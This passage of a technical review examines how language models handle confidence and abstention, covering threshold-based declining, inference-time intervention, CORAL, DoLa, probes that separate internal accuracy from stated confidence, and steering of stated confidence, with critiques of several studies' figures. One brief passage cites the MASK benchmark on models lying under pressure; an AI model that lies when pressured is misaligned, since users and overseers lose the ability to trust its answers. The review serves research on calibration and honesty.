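Naming the reply greatly changed how often the models declined, while the threshold had almost no effect. With the rule alone, the models even declined slightly less often as the threshold rose. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, they declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, which no fixed belief about the answer would justify.

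Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. With a prompt that contained no actual question, the average rose to 0.18. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't be the only reason for the failure, although some models used their own estimate as well as the one supplied.

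The models' high refusal rate, shown in the right-hand column, also lowered their scores. At a threshold of 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. For comparison, Moon recalibrated each model's P(True) on marked answers and used separate software to apply a threshold to it. This software answered 46% of the same questions with 71% accuracy, and scored higher for all 12 models. The models' self-assessments therefore contained useful information that the models failed to use when deciding whether to answer. However, the method depends on suitable marked answers. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, whose questions are often more obscure, the software scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than a model that declines every question.

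Larger models may respond better. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested in the journal version by Kalai and colleagues declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. By contrast, the 11 frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested on mathematics, medicine and science typically declined less than 1% of questions, even when an error carried a 100-point penalty. Differences in subject matter may explain part of this disagreement.

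Training has so far only partly succeeded in making models follow stated penalties or thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one mathematics model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its refusal rate rose by 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B to decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it had not seen in training, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction undid this effect too.

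### Which studies measured calibration

| Study | Main measures | Brier, ECE or AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Factuality scores, TruthfulQA | None |
| Liu and Wang | Accuracy of claims | All three |
| An and colleagues | F1 scores | None |
| An and Xu | F1 scores, accuracy | None |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Right, wrong and declined answers | None in the main results |
| Moon | Score at each threshold, share answered | All three, in some tests |

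The missing figures matter more for some of these studies than for others. Reinforced Hesitation raised accuracy on the answered questions well above what random refusals would give, so its models must have some resolution, although the confidence they would state is unknown. F1 scores are harder to interpret because they combine self-knowledge with a general readiness to answer. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate, but the remaining errors could be more confident than before, less confident or equally confident.

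One of Moon's experiments shows why a single measure would not settle the matter either. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B to state better-calibrated confidences, using three random starting points. Two of the resulting models stated 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. Across the three, the Brier score improved by 0.30 on average, because the original model had claimed near-certainty in almost every answer. But the stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

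For F-DPO, part of the missing evidence would be easy to obtain. Testers usually score TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options. They could use the same probabilities to compute a Brier score for a fixed set of events before and after training.

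## Editing activations toward truthful answers

Developers can also try to make a model's answers more truthful without retraining it, by changing its activations while it runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called ITI. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, a probe on the activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered questions. ITI is meant to close that gap by pushing the activations toward the pattern that goes with true answers.

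### How inference-time intervention works

The method acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them, and each adds its own small vector to the model's running state. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect labelled answers. Li and colleagues split the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each marked true or false.
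2. Probe the heads. They run the model on each pair, record every head's output at the last token, and train one linear probe per head to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads do no better than chance. The best reaches 83.3% on pairs held out from training.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. They settled on K = 48.
4. Find a direction θ for each chosen head, by subtracting its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones.
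5. Shift the heads. For every token the model generates, the software adds ασθ to each chosen head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ and α sets the strength. They used α = 15.

In each layer, these shifts add up to one vector that doesn't depend on the question or on what the model has written so far. A developer can therefore store it permanently in the model's bias terms, with almost no extra computation.

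### More true answers, fewer informative ones

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They tested the models only on questions they had not used to find the directions. The arrows run from the unedited model to the edited one.

| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple-choice accuracy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
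| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 25.7% → 25.9% | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |

The first column multiplies the score for truth by a score for informativeness, so a model can't raise it by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Dividing it by the second column gives the informativeness score, which fell from 99% to 98% for Alpaca and from 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Raising the editing strength α makes a model more truthful, but it also makes the model decline to answer more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score falls. Part of the gain in truth at high strengths therefore comes from declining to answer.

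The multiple-choice column shows how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. ITI hardly changed this rate in LLaMA-7B, but it raised the share of true written answers by 17.5 points. Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to find the directions for this model. Putting a few worked examples in its prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, higher than ITI alone, and adding ITI raised the score to 51.4%.

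Applied without adjustment, the directions also raised multiple-choice accuracy on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

### Why the drift measures do not show calibration

Li and colleagues report two numbers to check that the edit doesn't change the rest of the model's behaviour, and a reader could mistake either for a measure of calibration.

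Cross-entropy is the average log score of the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. Alpaca's rose from 2.56 to 2.92, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual next token fell from 7.7% to 5.4%. The model became worse at predicting text, but an average log score does not show how much of that decline is miscalibration. The score also measures prediction of the next token on a web page rather than whether an answer is right.

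The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. It can't distinguish an improvement in calibration from damage. If an overconfident model puts 0.95 on an answer that is right 70% of the time, lowering the probability to 0.70 corrects its calibration and gives a KL divergence of 0.32. If a second model correctly puts 0.70 on such an answer, raising the probability to 0.95 makes the model overconfident but gives a KL divergence of only 0.20. A low KL divergence does limit how much an edit can have changed, for better or worse, on text like the sample.

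### What a constant shift does to the odds

If a question has two possible answers and the edit always raises the score of the truer-looking one by the same amount d, it multiplies the odds of that answer by e^d. The table applies a factor of 4 to two kinds of question.

| Probability before | Probability after | Actual hit rate, misconception questions | Actual hit rate, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
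| 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 94% | 80% |

On the misconception questions, the unedited model's odds for true answers are four times too low, which could happen if people often write the false answer. The edit corrects this bias exactly, so the model becomes calibrated on those questions. But the same edit makes the model overconfident by 14 to 30 points on the ordinary questions, where it was already calibrated. TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because people get them wrong, so an edit tuned on it could improve calibration there and damage it on other questions.

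A fixed temperature would not reverse the damage, because it leaves even odds even, while this edit turns them into 4 to 1.

Treating the edit as evidence is another way to understand the condition. Suppose an independent judge could pick the true answer 83.3% of the time, the accuracy of the best probe. By Bayes' rule, its verdict would justify multiplying the odds of the answer it picked by 0.833/0.167, or about 5. Any other factor would give the verdict too little or too much weight. If the judge relied on information that the model's probabilities already reflected, the right factor would be closer to 1. ITI does not set the strength of its edit, α, by this standard. Li and colleagues chose α mainly for its effect on the combined TruthfulQA score, while also considering the two drift measures. For a model that always writes its likeliest answer, that score depends only on which answer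 is likeliest, not on how far its probability exceeds the others.

It is optimistic to assume that the edit always favours the truer answer. If the layers after the edit were linear, a constant vector would add a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the question. A vector that favoured "Astana" over "Almaty" on a question about Kazakhstan's capital would do so by the same margin on a question about its largest city, where "Almaty" is correct. Such an edit could make a model say "no" or "I have no comment" more often, but it could not distinguish true answers from false ones. Any real improvement must come from how later layers combine the vector with the content of the question, and the resulting shift in odds may differ from one question to the next.

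Strength also matters because each layer normalizes its input, rescaling it to a standard size. If the added vector is large, normalization shrinks everything else in the running state, including whatever distinguishes one question from another. That could flatten the answer probabilities and make a model less confident. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether ITI leads to overconfidence.

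### Calibration scores from a rival method

The most direct measurements come from Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They ran ITI as one of several baselines for their own method, on post-trained 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The baseline without editing used the same kind of few-shot prompt, with worked examples. The results for Mistral on their seven multiple-choice tests, before and after ITI, were:

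| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 59.0% | 0.185 → 0.177 | 0.226 → 0.226 | 0.724 → 0.696 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 61.4% → 61.5% | 0.032 → 0.120 | 0.197 → 0.178 | 0.576 → 0.684 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 66.7% | 0.150 → 0.163 | 0.184 → 0.217 | 0.635 → 0.684 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% → 61.9% | 0.086 → 0.260 | 0.218 → 0.223 | 0.625 → 0.723 |
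| HellaSwag | 81.2% → 74.4% | 0.329 → 0.122 | 0.243 → 0.218 | 0.679 → 0.634 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 50.4% → 50.2% | 0.114 → 0.114 | 0.245 → 0.225 | 0.702 → 0.605 |
| Math-MC (word problems) | 44.9% → 27.6% | 0.202 → 0.759 | 0.294 → 0.516 | 0.916 → 1.568 |

ITI appears to damage calibration on some datasets and improve it on others. ARC-Challenge looks like the cleanest case of damage, because accuracy stayed the same while ECE tripled. On HellaSwag, ECE improved. The unedited model got only 19% of those questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.19 of its ECE of 0.33, and the rest must be underconfidence. An edit that raised confidence would improve such a model's ECE even if it made the answers worse. Of the two proper scores on RACE, the Brier score improved and the log score got worse. That can happen if the edited confidences separate right answers from wrong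 ones better but include some extreme errors. An AUROC would help to check this, but Miao and colleagues do not include it among their measures.

ITI did not raise accuracy by more than a few hundredths of a point for any of the three models in any of these tests. Li and colleagues found a gain of more than four points on MMLU with LLaMA-7B. Because the edit failed to make answers more accurate here, these results don't show what happens to calibration when it succeeds.

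The figures for the three models also do not look like independent measurements, because they change by almost identical proportions, which is unlikely for models tested separately. On Math-MC, ECE rose from 0.202 to 0.759 for Mistral, from 0.051 to 0.193 for Qwen and from 0.131 to 0.494 for DeepSeek, a factor of about 3.77 each time. Accuracy on the same test fell to 61.4% of its former value in all three models, and on CommonsenseQA the log score rose by 7.7% in all three. Most of the other results follow the same pattern, with all three models sharing one factor for each test and measure.

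The ECE of 0.759 and Brier score of 0.516 reported for Mistral on Math-MC cannot both be right if they cover the same answers, because the Brier score can never be smaller than the square of ECE, which here is about 0.576. Within each bin, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome is at least the square of the average gap, and the same inequality holds when the bins are averaged.

The direct evidence is too weak to show whether ITI generally damages or preserves calibration. It consists of baseline figures from researchers who were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune ITI well. The figures cover only multiple-choice tests and show signs of an error.

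Miao and colleagues also report activation edits that barely changed calibration or accuracy. CorrSteer, a 2025 method, adds directions for individual features that correlate with correct answers. On MMLU, it left the DeepSeek model's accuracy at 51.0% and changed its ECE from 0.221 to 0.220. In the group's own trials with such features, steering with the 128 most helpful ones lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised ECE by 0.0014.

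### CORAL corrects the probabilities instead

CORAL reads the activations without changing them. It changes the answer by adjusting the output probabilities, although Miao and colleagues describe the method as steering.

The software runs the model once for each option of a multiple-choice question, with that option filled in as the answer. It averages the activations of one middle layer over the answer's tokens and passes them to a small neural network. The network predicts the residual y − p, where p is the probability the model gave the option, and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. The software subtracts the average prediction across the options from each prediction, so that the resulting corrections add up to zero. It then adds each correction to that option's p, replaces any negative result with zero, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

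For example, a model might give four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. If the corrections are −0.35, +0.30, +0.03 and +0.02, the new probabilities are 0.35, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.07, and the second option becomes the answer.

This should help calibration because Miao and colleagues train the small network on squared error, which in effect minimises a Brier score. The network's best prediction of r therefore brings p to the option's true chance of being correct. A penalty on large corrections, with weight λ, shrinks that prediction by a factor of 1 + λ, which leaves part of the error uncorrected. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can also change which option ranks first, and it can differ between two questions even if the model gave them identical probabilities.

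Across the three models, CORAL raised accuracy by an average of 10% and cut ECE by an average of 50% on tests whose questions resembled its training data. On four other tests, the average changes were 14% and 49%. The accuracy gains are relative, and equal about 6 and 8 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on RACE but by less than 2 on CommonsenseQA.

Some of the improvement goes beyond rescaling the model's confidence. On MMLU, the unedited Mistral model's Brier score was only 0.011 better than it would have been with a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. With CORAL, the margin was 0.051. These margins assume that the reported Brier score is for the chosen option, as its size suggests. The activations therefore seem to contain usable information about correctness that the model's own probabilities lack.

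CORAL needs 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions and an extra pass through the model for each answer option. It works only on multiple-choice questions, because free text has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities it could correct. CORAL shows that training with a proper score as the objective can improve accuracy and calibration together. It does not show that calibration is preserved by methods that push activations toward truth and ignore the resulting probabilities.

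### Directions that detect errors without correcting them

ITI assumes that pushing activations along a direction that separates true answers from false ones will also change the model's answers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions, trained probes to detect its wrong answers, and computed the direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added that direction at six strengths, positive and negative, just before the model began its answer. The edit corrected no errors in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

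A result of exactly zero suggests that the edit seldom changed an answer, because a disturbance large enough to change many answers would sometimes produce the right one by luck. The edit was much weaker than ITI. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position by at most three standard deviations, while Li and colleagues shifted 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every token. The questions also differed. A model that repeats a popular misconception may also represent the truth, so an edit could lead it to give the right answer, but an edit can't draw on a fact the model never learned, such as who won a minor tennis title. The experiment shows that being able to detect errors doesn't guarantee being able to correct them, but it does not refute ITI.

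Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's answer probability, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probes did. Its AUROC was 0.752 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.671 for the best probe, and 0.761 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.660. This matters for the argument from Bayes' rule, because if a probe's direction contains little that the probabilities do not already reflect, any large shift in the odds along that direction will exaggerate the evidence.

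CORAL's results appear to conflict with this, since its network found extra information in the activations. The training data may explain the difference. CORAL's network was trained on thousands of questions, using the activations for every answer option, right and wrong. Roy and colleagues trained linear probes on a few hundred questions, using only activations from the start of the model's own answer.

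### Letting the strength vary

The best edit strength may differ from question to question. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Bayat et al., 2024) introduces LITO, a method that tries to choose the strength for each question. LITO generates several answers at increasing strengths, and a trained classifier picks the one most likely to be correct. If all the answers seem too doubtful, LITO declines to answer.

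Choosing among answers edited at different strengths avoids the worst feature of a constant shift, because a question that needs no correction can keep its weakly edited answer. The system can also abstain, but as with other abstention methods, this does not correct the confidence of the remaining answers. Their token probabilities still reflect whichever edit was selected.

A developer who wanted to use the classifier's score in place of those probabilities would need to recalibrate it first, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose five answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and the classifier's estimates scatter around 50% by ten points in either direction. The answer with the highest estimate will usually score near 60%, although it is no more likely to be right than the others.

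### Side effects grow with strength

Other research has looked at the wider effects of steering on a model, though seldom at confidence. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, most of them activation edits, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The methods were used to make the model work one of 500 concepts into its replies, not to make it more truthful. The paper includes ITI in its catalogue of methods but does not test it.

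For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The most effective of these methods on the larger model raised the expression of the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while eleven measures of other abilities worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Any activation edit that expressed the concept more strongly than a plain written instruction also did more harm on average. At low strengths, some edits slightly improved unrelated abilities. On MMLU, some of these gains disappeared or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the edit, so the improvement did not come simply from disturbing the activations slightly.

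Yang and colleagues use 15 evaluation measures, none of which is calibration. One measures how strongly the reply expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects, covering relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, social bias (two measures), harmful requests (two measures) and TruthfulQA. The last three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The TruthfulQA measure counts only whether the model prefers the true option of two. Yang and colleagues determine that preference from the scores the model gives to both options, so a Brier score could be computed from the same runs.

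Steering can also change the wording of replies. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward dozens of behaviours, such as empathy or brevity, and had another language model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

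An edit can unintentionally make a model sound more or less sure without changing how often it is right. Similarity between two directions poorly predicts side effects, explaining at most 23% of their variation. The most common side effect was a change in how much the model elaborates. Since length alone changes answer probability, testers who compare answer probabilities before and after an edit should also compare answer lengths.

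These studies support being cautious about strong edits in general, but they do not show whether an edit toward truth would raise or lower confidence. Ong and colleagues scored how much uncertainty a reply expresses, but calibration also depends on how much uncertainty was warranted.

Edits aimed at honesty leave the same gap. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that an intervention based on representation engineering made models more honest when a prompt put them under pressure to lie. If the edit turns a lie into a sincere "Almaty, beyond doubt", honesty improves, while the answer remains false and far too confident. (Researchers can also steer a model's confidence itself, which is a different aim.)

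### Contrasting layers while decoding

DoLa, a decoding rule that Chuang and colleagues published in 2023, uses the activations without editing them. At each step, it compares the next-token probabilities computed from the final layer with those computed from an earlier layer. It favours tokens whose probability grows most from the earlier layer to the final one, on the theory that factual knowledge enters the prediction late. To avoid promoting nonsense, it considers only tokens that are reasonably likely at the final layer.

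Suppose the final layer gives "Almaty" a probability of 0.55 and "Astana" 0.40, while the earlier layer gave them 0.50 and 0.10. Almaty's probability has grown by a factor of 1.1 and Astana's by a factor of 4. Rescaling these factors to sum to 1 gives Astana a probability of 0.78, so it becomes the answer. This answer is correct, but the 0.78 reflects how much one token gained on another between two layers. There is no reason to expect 78% of such answers to be right, so a developer who wants a confidence estimate would have to recalibrate that number or use a different measure.

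Huang and colleagues tried DoLa on the confident factual errors that post-trained models make on short questions. DoLa removed only 8.3% of these errors, about the same share as voting among samples.

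## The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model that states the wrong confidence may lack any internal information about whether its answer is right, or it may have that information but fail to report it. Developers can supply missing information only through further training or an outside source, but they might be able to fix a reporting fault just by changing how the model turns its activations into a number. The RLVR model of Damani and colleagues had a reporting fault. Its stated confidence was near 100% for both right and wrong answers, while its token probabilities separated them fairly well.

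### A probe that tracks accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) make the most direct case for a fault in how models report their confidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B for only an answer, for only the likelihood of answering correctly, or, in a joint prompt, for both.

The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times with the answer-only prompt and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80, and on test questions such probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe, which used the confidence-only prompt, explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

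A high correlation does not guarantee calibration, so Miao and Ungar recalibrate the probe on separate questions before using it. Because the probe is applied before the model answers, its estimate can reflect that the model usually fails on a certain kind of problem, but it cannot distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same problem.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A linear probe is a list of weights, so it defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model. Two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely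 it is to be right separately from the confidence it states.

Perpendicular weights alone do not show that two probes measure different things. Suppose two activations are always equal, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second, with the same weight. The probes' weights are perpendicular, but their outputs are identical.

Miao and Ungar therefore also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. When they removed the accuracy directions from the activations, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they found between a combination of directions from one set and a combination from the other was 0.40. The signals share some information, but most of what predicts accuracy is only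 weakly related to the confidence the model states.

### Asking for the answer and the confidence together

Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. With the joint prompt, it was negative in every layer and fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high stated confidence resembled those associated with wrong answers.

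Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as engagement, which inflates confidence. The joint prompt in their appendix makes that explanation doubtful. In it, they ask the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and they write that they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout. If so, the model had not yet written any reasoning when they took the measurement, and the reversal came from the request to do both tasks.

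The paper reports no AUROC for the joint prompt, so we also can't tell how much worse the stated confidence became. But steering stated confidence under the joint prompt lowered the model's accuracy, which is a good reason to ask for confidence in a separate request.

### Reading one signal and steering the other

To build a steering vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question with 11 different framings. Most framings added a note about how sure the model should be, such as an instruction to assume it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for confidence ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions.

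Adding or subtracting this vector moved the Llama base model's average stated confidence on competition mathematics from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. Vectors from mathematics also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only weakly in Qwen. Vectors from base models shifted it in instruction-tuned models too, lowering the average for Llama's instruction-tuned version from 88% to 11%.

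Each subtraction compares a question with itself, so the vector leaves out how hard the question is. It controls how sure the model sounds and contains no information about when it ought to sound sure. The two-stage method takes that information from the accuracy probe:

1. The probe predicts the model's accuracy on the question, and the recalibrated prediction becomes the target.
2. The software looks up the steering strength that produces the target confidence on average, applies it, and asks the model for its confidence without asking for an answer.

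If the probe predicts 30% and the model's stated confidence would normally be 65%, the software steers the model until its expected stated confidence falls to 30%. The table shows the results on competition mathematics.

| Model | ECE, unsteered → steered | Squared gap per question, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.084 → 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.159 → 0.021 |
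| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.167 → 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction in calibration error, though the table's figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. They label the last column a Brier score, but it compares the average stated confidence with the share of correct answers among 50 attempts. This removes the p(1 − p) term, so the values look far better than Brier scores for single answers.

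The comparison also gives steering an advantage, because Miao and Ungar recalibrated the probe but not the unsteered confidence. Recalibration alone can bring ECE close to zero. Since the steering strength depends only on the probe, the steered confidence is the probe's prediction passed through the model, and a developer could show users that prediction directly. The experiment is good evidence that the activations contain information about accuracy, but it does not show that the model can report that information without steering.

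### Where the model computes its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it or earlier, as it finishes the answer. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained the model's answer, a line break, and later "Confidence:", after which the model gave its rating.

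Steering the activations at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the information is present just after the answer and reaches the colon in later layers.

A transplant experiment supports the same account. Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell although the question and answer were unchanged. Activations from another high-confidence case did not lower the rating. By blocking the colon's access to earlier tokens, they found that the model did not rebuild its confidence at the colon from the question and answer. Restoring the line-break activations after corrupting the answer recovered only part of the original confidence,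 so other routes probably contribute too.

The activations after the answer also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this additional information as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. But activations that predict a model's stated confidence may not predict whether its answer is correct.

### Correctness or commitment

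Kumaran (2026) tested that distinction in a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that it will have to make a decision later. It then sees its answer again and either commits to showing it to a user or abstains. Kumaran calculated how well the first rating predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness.

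Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For answer probability, the difference was close to zero.

This difference alone is weak evidence, because if a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below 60%, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it abstained, even if that confidence was a sincere but rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict and tested the remainder. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder of the label ratings predicted whether the model abstained with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness with a median of only 0.49, about chance. In the reverse test, the part of answer probability that those ratings could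 not predict still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69.

In these models, the information that stated confidence adds to answer probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to stick with its answer. This narrows the earlier claim about a richer evaluation. Stated confidence can still be the better guide in reasoning models, where the answer token's probability is often uninformative once the reasoning is complete. It separated right from wrong answers better than answer probability in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make.

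Probes on Gemma 4 31B showed the same imbalance. A linear probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran got about the same AUROC for correctness by combining the model's answer probability with its two stated ratings. On these factual questions, the activations at that position therefore contained little extra information about correctness, at least in a form a linear probe could find, so faulty reporting cannot be the whole explanation.

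### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They used two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. Their internal measure was the average score the model gave to high numbers such as 85 and 90, minus the average for low numbers such as 10 and 20.

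The researchers then replaced wrong answers with correct ones and selected the cases where this made the model much less confident. They compared the two runs and traced the difference to particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the internal preference for high numbers in those cases. The most important components were largely the same across three question sets.

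When Zhao and colleagues replaced the Qwen model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer, confidence fell almost as much as when they substituted the correct one. An unrelated phrase of similar length had the same effect. The inflated confidence seems tied to whatever answer the model itself produced, and these components do not detect whether that answer is false.

To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the average difference between the two runs by α and subtracted the result from the ten most important components while the model rated its answer. The table shows results on PopQA's short factual questions.

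| Strength α | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Moderate suppression worked best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger suppression disrupts other parts of the model's confidence estimate, or that an average direction fits individual answers only roughly. When the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in Llama, ECE improved but the Brier score got worse. The answers had not changed, so the Brier score's uncertainty term was the same, and the score most likely worsened because of a loss of resolution. The stronger edit brought the general level of confidence closer to the model's accuracy but reduced the difference in confidence between right and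 wrong answers.

Platt scaling, which passes the model's stated confidence through a fitted S-shaped curve, gave a lower ECE than the best steering strength in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. On PopQA with Llama, its ECE was 0.008, against 0.020 for steering. Platt scaling requires answers labeled correct or incorrect, but so does choosing the steering strength. Steering is more valuable as evidence about where overconfidence arises than as a way to remove it.

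### Correcting only the likely errors

Subtracting one vector from every answer's activations tends to lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how harmful that can be. Qwen3-4B solved mathematics problems and then stated whether it was confident, yes or no. It answered yes 97.5% of the time, and the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.665.

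If a developer lowered the score for "yes" by the same amount on every problem until 82% of the confident errors became "no", about 63% of the confident right answers would become "no" too. This estimate uses the AUROC of 0.665 and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A larger or smaller reduction would only change how many confident right answers the developer loses for each error corrected.

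Probe-conditioned intervention adds information about which answers to change. The model finishes its answer first, so the edit cannot affect it. While the model processes the fixed text that leads up to "yes" or "no", a probe in layer 18 estimates the probability s that a confident answer would be wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, the software multiplies the output of each attention head in the next four layers by

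1 + (g − 1)s,

where g is a number learned for that head. A head with g = 1 stays the same. Li and colleagues trained these numbers to push confident errors toward "no" while penalizing large reductions in confidence on right answers.

| Model and place of the edit | Confident errors changed to "no" | Confident right answers changed to "no" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no edit | | | 0.219 | 0.665 |
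| Qwen3-4B, last token before yes or no | 82.2% | 10.8% | 0.117 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 0.092 | 0.911 |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | | | 0.263 | 0.768 |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before yes or no | 52.5% | 11.6% | 0.169 | 0.817 |
| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 0.236 | 0.821 |

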